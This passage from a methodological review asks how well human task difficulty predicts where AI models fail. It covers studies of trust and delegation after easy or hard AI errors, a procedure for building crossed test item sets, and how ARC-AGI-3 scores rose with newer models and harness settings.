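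The probes' estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with the true scores. Their estimates of the model's own success rate were less accurate, at 0.40–0.64. A formula based only on the words in each problem reached 0.72–0.74 for human difficulty, so the text alone explains part of the probes' accuracy there. The model's success rate is also harder to predict because it is a noisier measure, particularly for GPT-OSS-20B, which attempted each problem only five times. Still, the two probes captured different information, since the probe for the model's own success was better than the students' scores at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail.

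GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised it from low to high, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. This correlation measures overlap only indirectly, because it uses estimated rather than actual failures, and the model also failed less often at the high setting. But the drop suggests that overlap may depend on how a system is configured as well as on which system it is. The model continued to reason for longer on problems that were harder for people, even when it reliably solved them. A user who sees a model take longer on a hard problem might therefore wrongly think it is likely to fail.

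Researchers who lack human data might ask a model to estimate how hard each question is for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on this task, using questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the American SAT. The difficulty data came from real students, with more than 300 answers for each medical question. The models were given the correct answer to each question. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

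The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Models can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is poor evidence that they have judged human difficulty correctly. Most of the advanced models' estimates fell in a narrow range and were too low. Asking each model to estimate from the viewpoint of weak, average and strong students, and averaging the answers, raised the mean correlation to 0.35, which is still too low for the estimates to replace data from people.

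Li and colleagues also calculated difficulty from the models' actual answers, treating the models as a group of students taking the exam. This measure correlated even less with the students' results than the models' difficulty estimates did. This suggests little overlap between the questions that students and models find hard on professional and academic exams, but strong models get most of these questions right, so the low correlation may be partly due to how few failures there were.

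### Mixed subjects, wide ranges and small panels

Combining subjects in one test can produce a correlation between human and model difficulty even when there is none within each subject. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of simple sums and olympiad problems. Within each half, human and model difficulty are unrelated, but the olympiad problems are harder for both people and the model, by two within-half standard deviations on each scale. Across the whole test, the correlation is 0.5. A participant predicting the model's success could benefit from this correlation just by knowing that olympiad problems are harder than sums.

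Mixing subjects can also hide overlap. If the questions in the second half were two standard deviations harder for people but two standard deviations easier for the model, the correlation across the whole test would be −0.5. The civil service questions could produce a milder version of this effect, because visual questions were far harder for the models than text questions with the same human success rate. Combining the two would obscure the clear pattern on text questions.

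A wide range of difficulty also raises the correlation within one subject. The software tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study take from seconds to hours, and the 83% of variation explained by the trend corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91. If the tasks had only a quarter of that spread (in standard deviations of log time) and the errors around the trend stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.48. Tasks that all take between 20 and 40 minutes would show an even weaker correlation. Figures from a wide range of tasks therefore don't apply to a narrower test.

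Having too few people answer each question lowers the observed correlation, as does giving the model too few attempts. The Dutch puzzles had three human answers each. If the people are treated as interchangeable, the group sizes imply a reliability of about 0.60 for the human scores. Correcting for this alone would raise GPT-4.1's correlation from 0.36 to about 0.47. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 18 human answers per puzzle.

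Only three people tried each puzzle, so some of the 43 puzzles that nobody solved went unsolved by bad luck. A standard statistical model of how difficulty varies (a beta distribution) reproduces the numbers of puzzles solved by zero, one, two and three people to within about one puzzle each. It implies that another native speaker would solve roughly 22% of the 43. These puzzles are hard for people, but 22% is a better human baseline than zero for GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.5%.

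### What overlap a tester may assume without measuring it

For text questions with definite answers, a tester should expect the correlation between human and model difficulty to be positive, but its size is much less certain. Correlations for single models run from about 0.05 for ChatGPT on school mathematics to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Spelling Bee. The true values are probably somewhat higher because the data are noisy. A reasonable working range is from zero to about 0.5.

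That range is too wide to correct a participant's score. If perceived and human difficulty correlate at 0.7, a participant who knows nothing about the AI could score anywhere from 0 to 0.35. A tester who hasn't measured the overlap therefore can't treat a correlation below about 0.35 as evidence of knowledge, and even a higher correlation is uncertain evidence if the test mixes subjects or covers a very wide range of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors were still concentrated on the puzzles that people found hardest, so a tester also can't safely assume that a strong model has no overlap because it solves most of the problems people can't.

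For questions that involve images, the existing comparisons don't support any assumption about how much human and model difficulty overlap, because the models scored so close to chance. A tester also can't safely reuse a figure from an earlier version of a system, or from the same system with a different reasoning setting. To measure the overlap, a tester needs repeated attempts by the system that participants will be asked about, and enough human answers to each question. For items like the Dutch puzzles, that means closer to twenty people than three.

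## Experiments on whether easy mistakes change how much people use an AI

If people judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans, a failure on an easy task should lower their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, as it did in the mathematics experiment. It should also make them use the AI less. Researchers have tested this by recording whether people follow an automated aid's advice, hand tasks to an AI, ask for a link to it or pay to use it. The results conflict. An older study of automated aids and a field experiment with a chatbot suggest that people use systems less when they make mistakes a person wouldn't, but a preregistered experiment published in 2026 found no clear effect of easy mistakes on use.

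### Why use is indirect evidence

Whether people use an AI depends partly on how well they expect it to perform compared with how well they do the task themselves. A bookkeeper who gets 80% of entries right has reason to use an AI as long as they expect it to do better than that. If an easy mistake lowers their expectation from 85% to 75%, they will stop using it, but if it lowers their expectation from 95% to 85%, they will keep using it, and a researcher who records only use will see no effect.

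Whether people use a system therefore depends partly on their confidence in their own ability, as well as their view of the system. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, describes simulations of a pasteurisation plant in which operators used unreliable automation when they could no longer run the plant by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people also rely on flawed aids to save effort for other tasks. Task difficulty can both increase and decrease use. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that a harder task can make people depend more on an aid, but the aid's more frequent errors on such tasks can make them trust it less.

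How much people use an AI is still some evidence of what they believe about it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported more trust in an AI were more likely to over-rely on it (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and less likely to under-rely on it (−0.74 to −0.90). The researchers calculated these correlations from averages at each level of trust, so the link for individual decisions is probably weaker. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites other work in which an aid's accuracy changed without a matching change in trust or use.

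### Automated aids that missed easy targets

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two studies in which people searched for targets with help from an automated aid. In one study, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the other, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the mistakes were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials than people whose aid made mistakes only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

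In the first study, people were more willing to follow an aid on difficult trials if those were the trials where it missed targets. People who had seen the aid make mistakes on easy trials also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall.

Human projection predicts this, but a simpler possible explanation is that easy mistakes do more damage just because they are easier to spot. On an easy trial, people can see the target for themselves and know that the aid has missed it. On a difficult trial, they may not be able to tell whether the aid is right or wrong.

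### Why projection should lead to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux modeled how projection would affect a firm that assigns easy and hard tasks to people or an AI. The firm knows how good people are but has to learn how good the AI is from its results, which it sees only for the tasks it gives the AI. They show that a firm that projects fully (λ = 1) will end up using the AI for every task or for none.

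Suppose people get 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard tasks right, while the AI gets 66% of each. A firm would do best to give the AI only the hard tasks. But a firm that starts this way sees the AI do far better than people on those tasks and concludes that the AI has greater ability. An agent that gets 66% of these hard tasks right should get 96% of the easy ones right, by the logistic formula used earlier. The firm therefore gives the AI the easy tasks too, although people do them better.

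The firm now sees the AI get 66% of each kind of task right. The single level of ability that best fits these results implies success rates of about 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both are above the human rates, so the firm keeps using the AI for everything. If it had started by giving the AI only the easy tasks, it would have seen the AI get 66% right, compared with 78% for people. It would have concluded that the AI was less able and stopped using it, so it would have received no further results to correct its mistake.

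Dreyfuss and Raux call a way of using the AI a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice given the belief that best fits the results it produces. Under full projection, using the AI for no tasks is always an equilibrium, using it for all tasks is one if its overall results are good enough, and using it for only one kind of task never is. In an extension where the AI improves over time, a firm that projects adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

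### An experiment with 60 delegation choices

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction with the success rates in the example. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, 30 easy for people and 30 hard, with a coloured border showing which kind each was. They gave each problem to a random person or the AI, saw whether their choice had succeeded and earned 3 cents if it had. Finally, for a larger bonus, they chose who would solve ten new problems of each kind.

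| Final choice | Expected successes on 10 easy problems | Expected successes on 10 hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people project more when an AI seems more human. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a person. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

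These figures support the prediction that a more human presentation leads more people to use an AI for everything. But adoption wasn't purely all-or-nothing, because most participants in both groups chose to use the AI for only one kind of problem. After 60 choices, many had evidently learned that the AI was better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones.

Some participants may also have chosen the AI for everything because of bad luck rather than projection. A participant who gave half of the easy problems to people and half to the AI had about a 30% chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as the people, which would be a good reason to use it for both kinds of problem. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of projection than the 34% alone.

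That difference comes from only 117 people. In an earlier run with 309 others, Dreyfuss and Raux also found that fewer people in the black-box group used the AI for everything, but the best choice was no more common in that group. They concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. For the second sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" level, which may also have prompted participants to think about human difficulty.

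The Morgan presentation also raised participants' initial expectations of the AI. Controlling for those expectations hardly changes the estimate, although a few stated percentages can't capture every effect a friendly presentation might have. Because the AI failed equally often on both kinds of problem in both groups, the experiment can't show whether failing an easy problem reduces use of an AI more than failing a hard one.

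### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one in a set whose answers the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

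The researchers chose five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words and received useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were. Another estimated each answer's *reasonableness*, defined as the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question as Dewey had. The answers in each pair had the same median usefulness but very different reasonableness.

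In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable of each pair for 451 parents and the less reasonable for the other 454. The less reasonable answers produced an 80% larger drop in the expected share of correct answers and a 75% larger drop in trust.

Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. These percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in choice of link.

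This is good evidence that the kind of mistake an AI makes can change what people believe about it and whether they choose it. But the experiment varied only how similar a wrong answer was to a helpful one. Both users in a pair had asked the same thing, so the question should have been about equally hard for a person to answer. People might react strongly to an absurd answer without expecting the chatbot to do worse on harder questions.

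### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

The most direct test so far is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues. They showed each of 577 adults in the United States an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, which ranged in complexity from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar feature. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

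Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results and bid to use it on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Bidding more or less than the tool's use is worth can only lower a participant's average earnings under this rule. Someone who cares only about average earnings and expects a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

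The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger drop after errors on simple diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The effect was no clearer among participants who saw several errors.

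The table compares the main effects on use. The intervals come from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Chose AI for everything: "Morgan" minus black box | 19 points | 4 to 35 points |
| Parenting chatbot | Chose the chatbot link: unreasonable minus reasonable mistakes | −9 points | −16 to −3 points |
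| Parenting chatbot | Used it within three weeks: unreasonable minus reasonable mistakes | −2 points | −4 to 0 points |
| Diagrams | Average bid: easy minus hard errors | −1 cent | −3 to 1 cents |

### Why the diagram experiment may have found no effect

Every participant in the diagram experiment saw the same ten tasks. When the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, it succeeded on the most complex ones, and when it failed on the most complex, it succeeded on the simplest. People lower their estimate of the tool's ability when it fails at an easy task and raise it when it succeeds at a hard one.

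Under the logistic formula, the two opposing effects cancel exactly. In the earlier example, an agent was equally likely to be weak or strong. The probability that it is weak rises from 50% to 61% whether it fails only the easy task or only the hard one. Once people have seen results on the same set of tasks, only the number of successes matters. A participant who projected human difficulty fully would therefore have had no reason to bid less after easy errors. The same opposing effects occur under other formulas that meet Dreyfuss and Raux's conditions, but they may not cancel exactly.

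Anthis and colleagues expected a difference for another reason. They thought easy errors would make the tool seem less predictable, so people who dislike risk would bid less. The null result is stronger evidence against that idea than against projection.

This also helps explain why the other experiments found effects. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw only one result, so success on a hard problem couldn't make up for failure on an easy one. Parents in the chatbot experiment saw the same three successes whichever mistakes followed. People using the target-detection aids may have noticed the aids' mistakes on easy trials but not their successes on difficult ones.

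The summary of results made it especially clear how often the tool had failed and succeeded, so participants didn't need to infer its general ability from the difficulty of particular tasks. A user who sees one strange mistake in everyday life doesn't know how often the tool fails.

The contrast in difficulty was also probably much weaker than in the mathematics experiment. Anthis and colleagues defined difficulty by a diagram's complexity instead of measuring how many people failed to draw it, and most adults could probably draw both a three-box and a seven-box diagram. With five errors, the most complex diagrams in the "easy" half of the set differed only slightly from the simplest ones in the "hard" half.

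The type of task also matters because participants wrote their own prompts, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their prompting rather than about the tool. Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation: both patterns of error were easy to notice. Participants saw the diagrams from simplest to most complex or the reverse, and a tool that reliably fails on simple diagrams may be odd but is still predictable. They propose testing error patterns that are harder to detect.

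### Familiarity with uneven AI and statistical power

People in 2026 may also have been less surprised by easy mistakes. Most of the people who judged ChatGPT in the 2023 mathematics experiment had never interacted with an AI, but by 2026 many more people had seen chatbots fail at simple things. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid roughly 10 cents less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Among participants who did so more often, bids did not differ significantly.

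This fits the idea that familiarity weakens the effect, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers didn't plan the comparison in advance, and they measured exposure to material about AI, not experience of using it. The standard errors also look too small. Each of the six conditions had about 96 participants, but the standard error for comparing rare with heavy consumers within one condition was about 1 cent, the same as for comparing the two halves of the whole sample, which included far more people. The analysis may have counted each person's eight bids as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

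Statistical power is a more serious concern. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which corresponds to a 10-point difference in the expected chance of success for a participant who bids according to average earnings. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations of ChatGPT by only about 5 points more than a hard one did. A difference of that size would change such a participant's bid by 2.5 cents, which is within the interval for the diagram experiment.

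Bids also responded weakly to what participants had seen. When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the value of using it fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. If bids reflect other changes in expectations just as weakly, a 5-point difference would lower them by less than 1 cent. An experiment of this size would usually miss such an effect.

### How use can stay the same while predictions follow human difficulty

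There are signs that easy errors affected beliefs about AI in the diagram experiment, even though they didn't clearly affect bids. Before and after the tasks, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Their ratings fell 0.09 points more after easy errors than after hard ones. The difference was significant in the researchers' one-sided test (*p* = 0.036), but the two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The statements were about AI in general, not about the diagram tool or any particular diagram.

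Observers can also project strongly without any difference in average use between groups. In the example where either pattern of results leaves a 61% chance that the agent is weak, an observer who projects fully will predict 92% success on an easy task, 65% on a medium one and 27% on a hard one, whether the agent failed the easy task or the hard one. Both groups of observers would therefore make the same average bid, even though every prediction followed human difficulty.

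A participant who had learned the tool's actual pattern could also make that average bid. After seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams, they would bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Two of the new diagrams were easier, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder, so these changes could cancel out in the average.

The average bid therefore can't distinguish people who projected human difficulty onto the tool from people who had learned where it fails, but bids for individual diagrams could. If participants who saw easy errors still bid less for complex diagrams than for simple ones, they were probably relying on human difficulty despite the evidence, although doubts about their own prompting could produce the same pattern. Anthis and colleagues have released their data, and also asked participants to predict whether the tool would succeed on each of the first ten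 diagrams. Those predictions would show more directly whether participants expected the tool to fail on diagrams that looked hard, and whether they changed their minds as they saw the results.

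## How to choose test items that separate human difficulty from model difficulty

A researcher can remove most of the confound before recruiting participants by using a *crossed item set*, in which human difficulty and model difficulty are statistically independent. The simplest version has equal numbers of four kinds of item. The examples below would suit only some chatbots.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
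|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Naming the capital of France | Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" |
| Hard for people | Translating a paragraph into Welsh | Solving a new olympiad problem |

The strawberry and Welsh items are *divergent items*: easy for people and hard for the model, or the other way round. People's intuitions fail on these items, but a test built only from them is a reversed set, which has a different flaw from an ordinary set.

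### Crossed sets and reversed sets

The table shows what four participants would score on 100 items if the system always passed or always failed each item. The ordinary sample has the same proportions as System A's results in the earlier example, where System A got 90% of easy items and 30% of hard items right.

| Item set | "The AI fails what people find hard" | The opposite rule | Always predicts success | Knows the system perfectly |
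|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 80% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Crossed: 25 items of each kind | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed: 50 of each divergent kind | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the crossed set, the system fails half of the items that are easy for people and half of those that are hard. Any strategy that depends only on whether an item is easy or hard for people therefore scores 50%.

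In the reversed set, the opposite rule scores as well as perfect knowledge. A participant could learn that rule without ever using an AI, just from hearing Steven Pinker's remark that hard problems are easy for AI and easy problems are hard, which Dreyfuss and Raux quote at the start of their paper. A researcher who used only divergent items would mistake someone who had merely heard this rule for an expert on the system.

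More generally, if a share *c* of the items are not divergent, the first rule scores *c* and its opposite scores 1 − *c*. Both rules score at chance only when *c* = ½.

### A procedure for building a crossed set

1. Collect a large pool of items and have at least twenty people attempt each one. They should come from the same population as the future participants but not be the same people.
2. Run the system at least twenty times on each item, with the exact version, prompt, tools and settings that participants will be asked about.
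3. Sort the items into the four cells, leaving out those near the middle on either scale. For example, "hard for the model" might mean failure on at least 80% of attempts and "easy" failure on at most 20%.
4. Choose equal numbers from each cell, pairing every item the model fails with one it passes that is about as hard for people.
5. Match the cells on topic, length and format.
6. Measure the chosen items again with new people and new attempts, and publish those figures.

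The people in step 1 should be separate from the participants. Otherwise, a participant's slip would raise the item's measured difficulty and also make that participant more doubtful about the AI, creating a chance link between difficulty and doubt.

Testers should also give people and the system the same task. Spitzer and colleagues point out that a model usually learns from its training data how common each answer is, while people often aren't told. They propose an experiment in which some participants see those frequencies first. Testers should at least use the same wording, answer options and marking rule for both.

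The people in step 1 should also rate how hard each item seems, because participants judge by perceived difficulty. If the items the model fails look harder than the ones it passes, participants who judge by appearance will still earn points, even when people fail both kinds of item equally often.

Settings matter in step 2 because they can move an item from one cell to another. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games without instructions, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a larger change on a single game. With the official software, no leading model got past the first of the game's six levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories.

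### Matching within and across the cells

Even with equal cells, participants can score above chance using human difficulty alone if "easy" and "hard" are broad categories. Suppose 100 items are split equally among four kinds, which people find increasingly hard in this order: easy items the model passes, easy items it fails, hard items it passes, hard items it fails. A participant who predicts success on the 25 easiest items and failure on the rest will score 75%. The pairing in step 4 prevents this because the two items in each pair are about equally hard for people.

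Topic can give participants a similar advantage. If all 25 items that are easy for people and hard for the model involve counting letters, and no other items do, someone who knows only that chatbots miscount letters can also score 75% by predicting failure on those items and success on the rest. The participant knows something true about the system, but the score suggests much wider knowledge. To fix this, the tester needs letter-counting items in all four cells, including words whose letters the model counts correctly.

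An item's format can affect which cell it falls into, because a model that guesses will pass about a quarter of four-option questions but almost no open questions. If open questions fill one cell and multiple-choice questions fill another, participants can use the format as a clue to whether the model will pass.

Testers should also check the answer key for every item the model appears to fail. Suppose that 2% of the items in a pool have a wrong key, and that the model fails 5% of the correctly keyed items but answers all the wrongly keyed ones correctly. Wrong keys then account for 29% of its apparent failures, and no knowledge of the model could help people predict those.

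For a strong model, the hardest cell to fill is items that are easy for people but hard for the model. In the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 4.7% of its attempts at puzzles that all three people had solved. Even if all those failures came from puzzles it never solves, finding 25 such puzzles would require testing about 530 that people find easy. Candidates are easier to find in spelling games and other tasks on which models and people are known to differ, but each topic must then supply items for the other cells too.

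Before recruiting anyone, the tester can calculate how four simple strategies would score on the finished set: always predicting success, predicting success only on items humans find easy, predicting success only on items humans find hard, and predicting by topic. If any of them scores well above 50%, the set needs more work.

### Why items chosen for extreme results drift back

Choosing items by the model's results also selects some items whose results were due to chance. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 items that are easy for people. The model fails 50 of them on 90% of attempts and the other 950 on 20%. A tester wants to find the 50 but sees only a few attempts at each item.

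| Items the tester keeps | Number kept | Share that are really hard for the model | Failure rate when chosen | Failure rate on new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on the only attempt | 235 | 19% | 100% | 33% |
| Failed on all three attempts | 44 | 83% | 100% | 78% |
| Failed on at least eight of ten | 47 | over 99% | 92% | 90% |

If the tester runs the model only once on each item, 190 of the 235 items in this cell are ones the model usually gets right but happened to get wrong. If the tester also marks participants' predictions against that attempt, someone who knows the model perfectly will predict success on those 190 items and score only 19% on the cell.

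The drift is worst where real cases are rare. If 50 of 1,000 items are truly hard for the model, even a small chance of failing each of the other 950 can produce more apparent failures than the 50 hard items do. Items on which human and model difficulty diverge are usually rare, so their cells lose the most on retest.

Retesting and keeping only the items the model fails again helps, but it is another round of selection. After one failed attempt and one failed retest, about 79 items would remain, and the model would fail only 56% of new attempts at them. The final figures must therefore come from attempts not used to choose the items.

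The same thing happens with human data. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC-AGI tests, describes a human study of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The study had over 1,700 attempts at 400 tasks, or about four per task. A task that 60% of people can solve has a 13% chance of being solved in all four attempts, which would make it look as easy as one that everybody solves.

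### Controls in earlier output-prediction tests

Researchers who ask people to predict a model's outputs have long worried that participants could score well without understanding the model. Their controls remove other shortcuts, but participants could still score well under most of them by relying on how hard each item is for humans.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Students with some training in computing or statistics saw 16 examples of a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. Hase and Bansal chose the new cases so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, with both labels equally common in each half. A participant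 who always gave the true label would therefore score 50%.

Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures removes the base rate but leaves any overlap between human and model difficulty in place. If a researcher drew 50 successes and 50 failures from System A's results, 75% of the successes would be easy items and 87.5% of the failures would be hard ones. Predicting that the AI fails on items people find hard and succeeds on the rest would be right 81% of the time, slightly more often than on the ordinary sample.

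With only two labels, participants can predict the classifier's output without thinking about difficulty. Suppose they correctly label 90% of the reviews the classifier gets right, but only 70% of those it gets wrong, because some reviews confuse everyone. If they give their own opinion of each review, they will match the classifier on 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, for an average score of 60%. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 69.7% on new cases. They may have learned some of that from the 16 examples, but we can't tell from the test how much.

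Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar result using language models instead of human participants. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got right, and half were ones it got wrong. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs even when they knew only the task and the names of the labels. Predicting every correct output would have given them 50%, so they must also have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Language models may share more errors with a classifier than people do, so the effect may not be the same size in human participants.

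Poché and colleagues recommend including more items that the classifier gets wrong and using tasks that participants can't easily solve themselves. With more errors, participants who always give the true label will predict the classifier's answers less accurately. But human difficulty can still predict which items the classifier gets wrong.

Hase and Bansal's other main control deals with human difficulty. Participants predicted the same cases before and after seeing explanations, and the researchers measured the change in score. A participant who relies on human difficulty both times will show no change. The clearest gain was 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20), for the explanation method LIME on the income records. But this design measures the effect of an explanation and doesn't measure how much a participant knew beforehand. All ten groups received explanations, so the gain could also include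 some benefit from seeing the examples twice.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a random sample of images and questions in their first experiment. Participants predicted correctly 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting success. To correct for the base rate, the researchers then gave the model's successes and failures equal weight. Participants scored 54.2% on this measure, against 50% for always predicting success. It follows that they predicted success on 79% of the items the model got right and on 70% of those it got wrong.

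A tendency to expect failure on confusing images could produce a difference of that size. The marking rule makes this more likely because it made items harder for the model when people disagreed about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched at least three of ten human answers, so no answer could be correct on an image where all ten people gave different answers.

In a later experiment, each participant saw a single question, such as "How many people are there?", with 100 different images, so they couldn't score points just by knowing which questions are hard. But the images still vary in difficulty, since a crowd is harder to count than a couple, for people and probably for the model.

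Some of these participants learned after each of the first 50 predictions whether the model had been right. On the remaining 50 images, they scored 13 points higher than participants who had received no feedback. The images were similarly hard for both groups, so human difficulty can't explain the gain unless feedback taught people how much to rely on it, which would be real knowledge of the model. But feedback also shows how often the model answers that particular question correctly. If the model were right on 30% of images, a participant could score 70% by learning to predict failure every time.

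Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment came closest to a crossed set, because the AI did equally well on the easy and the hard problems. However, they did not sort individual problems by whether the AI reliably passed or failed them. Without that step, knowing the system can still do little to improve people's scores, even on a test where predicting from human difficulty no longer helps.

### How ARC-AGI-3 stopped being hard for models

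An item that separates human difficulty from model difficulty may stop doing so when the model changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example of a test built around this gap. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the test, states the aim of making every version easy for humans and hard for AI. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the test's games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%.

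| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first two scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the third from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last two from ARC Prize. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that a newer model had reached 100%. TecStudio is a small Brazilian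 news site, and ARC Prize does not appear to have confirmed the result.

These scores depend on how many moves a model uses, so they aren't success rates. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each completed level earns the ratio of human moves to AI moves, squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that finished every level in twice as many moves as the human standard would score 25%. To sort games into cells, a tester would need to know how often the model completes them.

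A game can also be solvable by people without being easy for them. The human standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, so several of the ten may have struggled. Human difficulty, measured as the share of people who fail, could be well above zero for some games.

Even with these qualifications, a test built around such games in March would have been badly out of date by September. Suppose a crossed set of 100 items used them for the 25 that are easy for people and hard for the model, and a new model passes all 25 while its other results stay the same. The rule "the AI fails what people find hard" would then be right on 75% of items instead of 50%. A participant who had learned the old model's pattern perfectly would also score 75%, because they would wrongly predict failure on the 25 games, so their score would no longer distinguish them from someone following the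 rule.

Keeping items secret slows this down but doesn't prevent it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on software for playing the games, lists 25 public games and 110 that are not released for general research. ARC Prize used unreleased games for Astra's scores, so the model can't have earned them just by memorising published solutions. Knowing the format may still help developers. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

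A tester should rerun the system on every item shortly before the study and again when it ends. Where possible, the study should use a fixed version of the model, because a company can update a chatbot while participants are still making predictions. A published item set should include a date, the model version and its settings. Anyone using the set with another system may be able to keep the human difficulty figures, but will have to sort the items again by model difficulty.

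### What a crossed set costs

A crossed set contains far more divergent items than people meet in everyday use. The system also fails half of the set, even if it fails only 5% of what users normally ask. A person who expects the system to succeed nearly every time may be well calibrated for everyday use but do badly on the test. Telling participants that the system fails half of the items reduces this problem without revealing which half. Hase and Bansal did much the same, and checked beforehand that participants understood how the cases were balanced.

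Participants may also leave with a worse opinion of the system than it deserves, or believing that human difficulty is never a useful guide. Researchers should explain at the end how they chose the items.

Relying on human difficulty can also work well in practice, as it would for a user of System A. If that user scored 50% on the crossed set, the score would accurately measure what they know about the system beyond human difficulty, but it would be a poor guide to how well they would manage at work.

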